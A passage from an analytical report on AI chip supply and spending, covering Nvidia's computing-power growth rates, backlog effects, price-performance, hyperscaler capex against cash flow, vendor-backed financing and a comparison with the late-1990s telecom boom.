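The range in the last row depends on whether the 2021 figures include the three-month delay. With 2021 as the starting level, most of the jump disappears, but the growth rate still rises from 2.1x to 2.7x a year, or to 2.5x by Epoch AI's latest estimate. After five years, additions growing 2.5x a year are 2.4 times as large as additions growing 2.1x a year.

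The usual 90 percent range for the later growth rate, 2.4x to 2.9x, excludes 2.1x, but it is too narrow because it treats the eight quarters as independent measurements. Neighbouring calendar quarters share data from the same fiscal quarter, and an error in a chip's price affects several quarters in a row. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* reports that the original figures for some companies cover half a year or a whole year. The eight quarters may therefore contain only as much information as three or four independent ones.

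The eight quarters also include the whole switch from Hopper to Blackwell but no complete product cycle after it. A fit that begins with one generation at its peak and ends with the next can give a growth rate different from that of any full cycle.

Choosing the break after seeing the data also makes it look more significant than it is. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the best fit will often find a "break" in a series that has none. The release of ChatGPT provides a date that doesn't depend on the data, but it came while Nvidia was changing products, so the regression cannot separate their effects.

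The evidence for any slowdown since 2024 is similarly weak. Nvidia's additions to computing power grew at a trend rate of 2.7x a year in 2024 and 2.1x a year in 2025. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and with so few quarters of data it would need to exceed two to be statistically significant. Epoch AI's analysis of a longer period was also inconclusive.

### How the starting date changes the answer

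A single growth rate fitted across the surge depends heavily on which quarter the fit starts in. Each rate below comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of Nvidia's quarterly additions through the fourth quarter of 2025.

| First quarter of the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 3.1x |
| Q4 2022 | 3.3x |
| Q1 2023 | 3.1x |
| Q1 2024 | 2.7x |
| Q1 2025 | 2.1x |

Every fit that includes the whole surge gives growth of more than 3x a year, while every fit that begins after it gives less. Nvidia's yearly additions grew between 3x and 3.3x in only one of these years, 2024, when they tripled. A forecaster who uses 3.3x therefore assumes that something like the 2023 surge will recur regularly.

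The stock has the same problem in earlier years. It grew more than ninefold in 2018, when Volta chips with new matrix units joined a small stock of much slower chips. Starting at the end of 2017 instead of 2018 raises average growth up to the end of 2024 from 2.3x to 2.8x a year. It also raises the pre-boom average to 3.3x, which would make growth since 2022 look like a slowdown. The end of 2017 is a poor starting point because the stock was tiny and the gain that followed came from a single change in chip design. But the H100's arrival in 2023 was also a change in chip design, so it is inconsistent to exclude the 2018 change and include the 2023 one.

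AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of AI forecasts published in 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25x a year, close to the older trend. The stock would rise from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. The growth rate combined a 1.35x annual gain in chip efficiency with a 1.65x annual rise in chip production.

At that rate the stock would have reached about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of roughly 20 million. The forecast's starting stock was too high and its growth rate was too low, and these errors largely offset each other. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 7 million at the end of 2024. To grow from 20 million to the forecast's target of 100 million by the end of 2027, the stock would need to increase 2.24x a year, so the target is still plausible.

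### Growth up to mid-2026

The latest figures cover a period after the stock was catching up. Epoch AI estimated in November that the total computing power of all AI chips sold had grown 2.6x in a year. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates that growth from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The January database shows growth of 3.5x in the year before, from 3.6 million H100e to 12.7 million.

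Growth in the stock slowed even though sales kept rising. If the stock grew 2.6x from 12.7 million H100e, chip designers sold about 20 million H100e in the latest year, compared with 9 million the year before. Annual sales thus grew about 2.2x, close to the rate before the boom. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI has revised its database since January. It also covers a period almost entirely before Nvidia recorded any sales of Rubin, so it may reflect the low part of a product cycle.

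Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x over the same year, with a 90 percent range of 4.2x to 5.1x. Epoch AI measures this capacity with its Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. The index depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of this capacity but only 50 percent of the peak computing power.

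Much of that gain will not recur soon. In Epoch AI's model, the GB300, a Blackwell system, has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 per processor, but its successor, Vera Rubin, has only 2.2 times that of the GB300. The capacity of chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 was 3.3 times that of chips sold a year earlier. Because sales grew more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth has to slow unless sales growth speeds up. The index is also theoretical. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

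### When a backlog looks like faster growth

A single jump in demand for chips can cause several years of fast sales growth if manufacturers cannot meet it at once. Buyers who cannot get chips in the first year still want them in the second, so sales grow as fast as manufacturers can expand production until they clear the backlog.

In the example below, orders have been growing 2.1x a year. In year 1 they jump to four times the level on their old trend, then grow 2.1x a year again. Factories can at most triple their output each year, and nobody cancels an order.

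| Year | New orders | Orders waiting from earlier years | Output | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 840 | 0 | 300 | 3.0x |
| 2 | 1,764 | 540 | 900 | 3.0x |
| 3 | 3,704 | 1,404 | 2,700 | 3.0x |
| 4 | 7,779 | 2,408 | 8,100 | 3.0x |
| 5 | 16,336 | 2,087 | 18,423 | 2.3x |
| 6 | 34,306 | 0 | 34,306 | 1.9x |

Output triples four years in a row, exactly as it would if demand had permanently begun tripling every year, so no regression on the first four years of sales could distinguish the two cases. Growth then drops below its old rate for a year, because filling the last of the waiting orders had raised output in year 5.

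The actual record resembles the middle of this table. The computing power Nvidia added each year grew 3.8x in 2023, 3.0x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025, while packaging and then memory limited production. On this reading, growth has exceeded 2.1x since 2024 partly because suppliers were still delivering computing power that buyers wanted in 2023, and the excess should fade once supply catches up.

If demand had jumped once and then grown at its old rate, the backlog of orders should have shrunk as output rose. The H100 shortage seems to have eased in 2024, but TSMC's packaging shortage was about as severe in mid-2026 as in 2023, even after capacity had grown around eightfold, which a single jump in demand would not explain.

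Rental prices also point to new demand. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and said OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, largely because of demand for software that writes code and carries out tasks. Hardly any of that demand existed in 2023, so it can't be left over from the first surge.

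The backlog argument therefore fits 2024 better than 2026, but it could apply again to the newer demand. If AI agents have caused a second jump in demand, manufacturers will need years to meet it, and sales will keep growing quickly during that time even if demand growth has already slowed again.

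## Whether the spending can keep growing

Additions of computing power have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Whether they can continue at that rate depends on two other growth rates:

growth of additions = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

If spending grows 1.5 times in a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, the amount of computing power added per year grows 2.1 times. Spending can grow only as fast as buyers can earn or borrow more money.

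### How fast price-performance improves

Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate was 45 percent.

Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Hopper chips, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose by only about 2 percent. The 49 percent average may be too high as a long-run rate because it covers a full change of chip generation but not the slow period that followed. Epoch AI estimates the historical rate at about 30 percent.

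The 49 percent rate also uses a different unit from the rest of the growth figures. That unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so fast 4-bit arithmetic can raise a chip's score. The GB300, which contains the B300 processor, scores about 1.5 times as high as the GB200, which contains the B200. Both processors count as 2.53 H100e, so the difference probably comes from 4-bit speed. If the GB300 had the same score as the GB200, price-performance would have grown about 40 percent a year. Additions would then have grown 2.7x in 2025 instead of 3.1x, and the 2.7x figure matches Epoch AI's separate estimate in H100e.

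Buyers can also get more computing power per dollar by switching suppliers. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. Moving a tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the v6e would give a one-time increase of about 15 percent in average performance per dollar. The v6e's price here is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would probably pay more.

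### The spending needed for 2.5x growth

Because price-performance improves 49 percent a year, spending must grow about 1.7x a year for additions to computing power to grow 2.5x. The table starts from the $60 billion that buyers spent on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025. It assumes that world output is $115 trillion in 2026 and grows 3 percent a year.

| Fourth quarter of | Accelerator spending in the quarter ($ billion) | Annual rate ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
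|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.2% |
| 2026 | 102 | 0.41 | 0.4% |
| 2027 | 174 | 0.69 | 0.6% |
| 2028 | 295 | 1.2 | 1.0% |
| 2029 | 502 | 2.0 | 1.6% |
| 2030 | 854 | 3.4 | 2.6% |

The spending needed in 2030 depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves. If it improves by 66 percent a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, spending would need to reach about $470 billion a quarter. At 36 percent, the bottom of the range, spending would need to reach $1.3 trillion a quarter, and at 40 percent, which fits H100e better, $1.1 trillion.

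Even $850 billion is more than the current combined quarterly revenue of seven of the largest technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX took in $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 20.5 percent from a year earlier, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If their revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2030, and world spending on accelerators that quarter would equal 60 percent of it.

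Buildings, power equipment and networking add to the cost. Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it then grew 1.7x a year, it would reach about $8.4 trillion in 2030, or 6.5 percent of world output on the table's assumptions. Spending from 2026 to 2030 would total nearly $19 trillion.

The Information reports a much lower figure, concluding that the investment could approach $7 trillion. It combines a McKinsey projection that data-center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 with Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. If the $7 trillion covered 2026 to 2030 and spending started at $1 trillion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 17 percent a year to reach that total.

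Spending 2.6 percent of world output on chips is possible, but AI would have to earn enough to justify it. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the leading AI developers, whose computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Once they use most of the world's supply, sustaining that pace would require AI capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

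### Spending growth in 2025 and 2026

Total spending on accelerators, summed across the chip types in Epoch AI's table, was $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Each cell below shows a quarter's spending in billions of dollars and the growth factor over the same quarter a year earlier.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 |
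| 2024 | 22.4 (5.9x) | 26.9 (3.5x) | 32.4 (2.7x) | 38.5 (2.5x) |
| 2025 | 42.0 (1.9x) | 42.9 (1.6x) | 50.9 (1.6x) | 60.1 (1.6x) |

From the second quarter of 2025, spending grew 1.6x a year, slightly less than the 1.7x that the projection requires. Additions of computing power still grew fast because the switch to Blackwell was raising price-performance. If spending had continued to grow at 1.6x a year, that growth in additions would have slowed once the switch was complete.

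Spending growth then picked up in 2026. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was about $43 billion, according to Epoch AI's figures, and buyers spent about $40 billion on its chips in roughly the same months. A year later, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion. If compute made up about 80 percent of that, as it did in the previous quarter, and chips made up the same share of compute revenue as in 2025, buyers spent around $80 billion on the chips. That is twice as much as a year earlier and more than the 1.7x path requires.

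Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour orders at agreed prices, so higher chip prices probably explain little of this increase. The price increases planned for fiscal 2028 will reduce the computing power that each dollar buys. If prices rose 10 percent, for example, revenue growth of 75 percent would mean only 59 percent more equipment.

### If spending levels off

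Even if spending stayed flat, computing power would keep growing for years. The next table starts with 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and assumes that additions grow 2.5x in 2026. In the last two columns, price-performance then improves 40 percent a year. The figures are in millions of H100e, with the stock's growth factor in brackets. They do not subtract retired chips.

| End of year | Additions keep growing 2.5x | Spending stays at its 2026 level | Spending halves in 2027, then stays flat |
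|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 (2.6x) | 100 (1.9x) | 77 (1.4x) |
| 2028 | 345 (2.5x) | 165 (1.7x) | 109 (1.4x) |
| 2029 | 866 (2.5x) | 257 (1.6x) | 155 (1.4x) |
| 2030 | 2,168 (2.5x) | 385 (1.5x) | 219 (1.4x) |

With flat spending, the world would have less than a fifth as much computing power in 2030 as on the current trend. Additions to computing power would grow 1.4x a year, far below the pre-boom rate of about 2.1x. Within two to four years they would be back on most of the old paths considered earlier, so there would be a boom and bust even though spending did not fall.

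### Forecasts and orders for 2027

Analysts and suppliers expect spending to keep growing quickly for at least another year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast for nine American and Chinese cloud companies. TrendForce expects their capital spending to more than double to $957 billion in 2026, then rise 60 percent to over $1.5 trillion in 2027. It had earlier predicted a 50 percent rise for 2027.

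Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. That is 1.5 to 1.6 times what they are likely to spend in 2026, depending on whether the bank includes Oracle. Nvidia forecasts that its revenue will grow 1.75x over roughly the same period. With price-performance improving 40 to 49 percent a year, spending growth of 1.5x to 1.75x would raise additions of computing power 2.1x to 2.6x. That range runs from the pre-boom rate to slightly above the rate since 2024.

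Nvidia has backed its forecast with orders to suppliers. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, mainly because of memory contracts lasting several years. About $203 billion of this falls in fiscal 2028. At the gross margin of 72 to 73 percent that Nvidia expects that year, $203 billion of costs would support about $740 billion of revenue. Fiscal 2027 revenue is on course for about $425 billion, and 75 percent growth would also bring it to about $740 billion. But Nvidia would still owe its suppliers the money if its customers bought less.

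TSMC is also optimistic. C. C. Wei said in October that the company's earlier estimate of AI accelerator revenue growth through 2029 might be too low, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). He also said that TSMC's checks on U.S. data centers had gone well, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量*. He was more cautious about consumer products in 2027 because component prices were rising and the economy was uncertain.

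Some buyers plan much faster growth. SpaceX expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. To carry out the 2027 plan, the company would need to find most of the extra money, about $190 billion, within a year.

AI revenue is the best evidence that customers will pay for the new data centers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent.

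David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia has argued that revenue is far too low, calculating that the industry needs $600 billion a year to justify its infrastructure spending. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares that with the $50 billion to $100 billion that AI brought in, using figures from early 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI alone have since reached the middle of that range, and Google and Meta count the revenue from using AI to select ads and posts as ordinary advertising sales. The comparison is therefore too pessimistic about the return on existing chips. But capital spending is rising faster than cloud revenue, and Google's managers have acknowledged that AI answers do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

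### Capex and operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before investment spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared it with cash capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since the second quarter of 2023, capex had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of the cash-flow trend moved that crossing by only about one quarter either way.

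The companies' combined capex exceeded their operating cash flow slightly earlier than expected, in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Finance.ua gives third-quarter figures for four of the companies.

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | When Epoch AI's trends had capex overtaking cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | early 2027 |
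| Meta | −2.1 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | third quarter of 2028 |

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined $36.4 billion. Meta's turned negative for the first time since its shares began trading in 2012. One quarter may exaggerate the change, because cash flow is seasonal and Amazon collects much of its money in the fourth quarter. The four companies still lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results.

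The four companies spent $207 billion in the quarter, so their operations brought in roughly $180 billion. If that amount grew 23 percent a year, it would reach about $435 billion a quarter by the end of 2030, about half of the $850 billion that the 1.7x path requires for accelerators alone. If accelerator spending grew only as fast as the companies' cash flow, additions would grow 1.7x to 1.8x a year. Buyers could not sustain even the pre-boom rate from their own income alone.

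A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A $100 server that lasts five years uses $100 of cash at once but reduces profit by $20 a year. Epoch AI notes that all five companies remain profitable and their profits are growing.

Profits will come under more pressure later. If capex grows 1.7x a year and equipment lasts five years, yearly depreciation is only about 45 percent of current capex, because much of it is for equipment bought in earlier years, when capex was lower. If capex then stopped growing, depreciation would keep rising for four more years until it equalled capex. Companies that levelled off their spending would therefore see their cash flow improve while their profits suffered.

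For now, outside money is covering the gap. The five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares. The Decoder says all the companies except Oracle hold large cash reserves.

Bank of America's 2027 estimate implies a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, which is still small compared with total spending, at 14 percent of capex. But the shortfall is widening. The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters figures in which the five companies' annual capex rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while the money coming in rises by roughly $340 billion. In July, Apollo (2026) found that analysts had raised their forecasts of the companies' operating cash flow but had raised their capex forecasts even more.

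The investment bank Jefferies warns that the companies may be overinvesting. It expected AI spending to take 92 percent of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41 percent in 2023, according to NewKerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). That increase would let AI spending grow 2.2-fold over three years even if cash flow stayed flat, but the share can't rise that much again without heavy borrowing.

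### Suppliers that help their customers borrow

AI developers and small cloud companies have much less cash than the hyperscalers, and they increasingly borrow with help from the companies that sell them equipment. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers and chips and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power.

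About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little to repay it. Google similarly backs the rent on the data centers.

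Broadcom's promise made the loans cheaper. The largest part of the protected debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion carries 8.5 percent. Lenders who accepted the higher rate took a direct risk on Anthropic, which supports Hutcheson's conclusion, but they supplied only 13 percent of the money for the chips. The chips are also weak collateral, because at current rates of improvement, new chips with the same performance would cost about a third as much after three years.

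This arrangement is often called circular financing, because a supplier takes on risk to help customers buy its products. Nvidia does it on a larger scale, with guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a data-center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. In another $32 billion of agreements with small cloud companies, Nvidia sells them hardware and takes a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

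Such guarantees increase Nvidia's sales while customers can pay. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, Nvidia would lose sales and owe money on its guarantees at the same time. It could afford the loss today, since its net income was $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, but a slump would also reduce its income.

The Information disagrees with Hutcheson and calls capital the main bottleneck. Its report accompanies a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, small cloud companies without large existing businesses to pay for their data centers. Both views can be right, because a developer backed by Broadcom or Google can borrow tens of billions of dollars, while a company without such a backer may struggle to.

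Hutcheson's evidence also covers only the near term. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which could cost up to $1 trillion by Huang's estimate. On the 1.7x path, the world's yearly AI capex would have to rise by about $700 billion in 2027 alone.

### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

American telecom companies also built far ahead of their income. In the roughly five years after a 1996 law opened their markets to more competition, they invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable and other equipment. Executives often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, but the industry had mistaken a two-year surge for lasting growth. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic had grown at close to the claimed rate only in 1995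 and 1996, and had roughly doubled each year before and after.

By the early 2000s only a few percent of the installed fibre was in use, and prices collapsed. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt in 2002. Telecom suppliers had lent their customers money too. Lucent, a leading equipment maker, had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000, equal to 28 percent of its annual revenue. Its revenue fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12 billion in fiscal 2002.

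Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is also about 28 percent of its expected revenue for the year. But Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, which gives it a much larger cushion than Lucent had. The hyperscalers still pay for most of their investment from cash flow, while many telecom companies depended on debt from the start. The price of renting AI chips rose in 2026, so there is no sign yet of idle capacity like the telecom companies' unused fibre.

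Unused fibre kept its value better than unused chips would. Fibre can last for decades, so later companies could buy it cheaply and use it, while an AI chip probably lasts three to six years and soon has to compete with much better chips. That rapid improvement would also soften the effect of a spending slump on computing power. If accelerator spending fell by nearly 60 percent in two years, as Lucent's revenue did, the computing power added each year would end up only about 6 to 17 percent lower, because each dollar would buy about twice as much.
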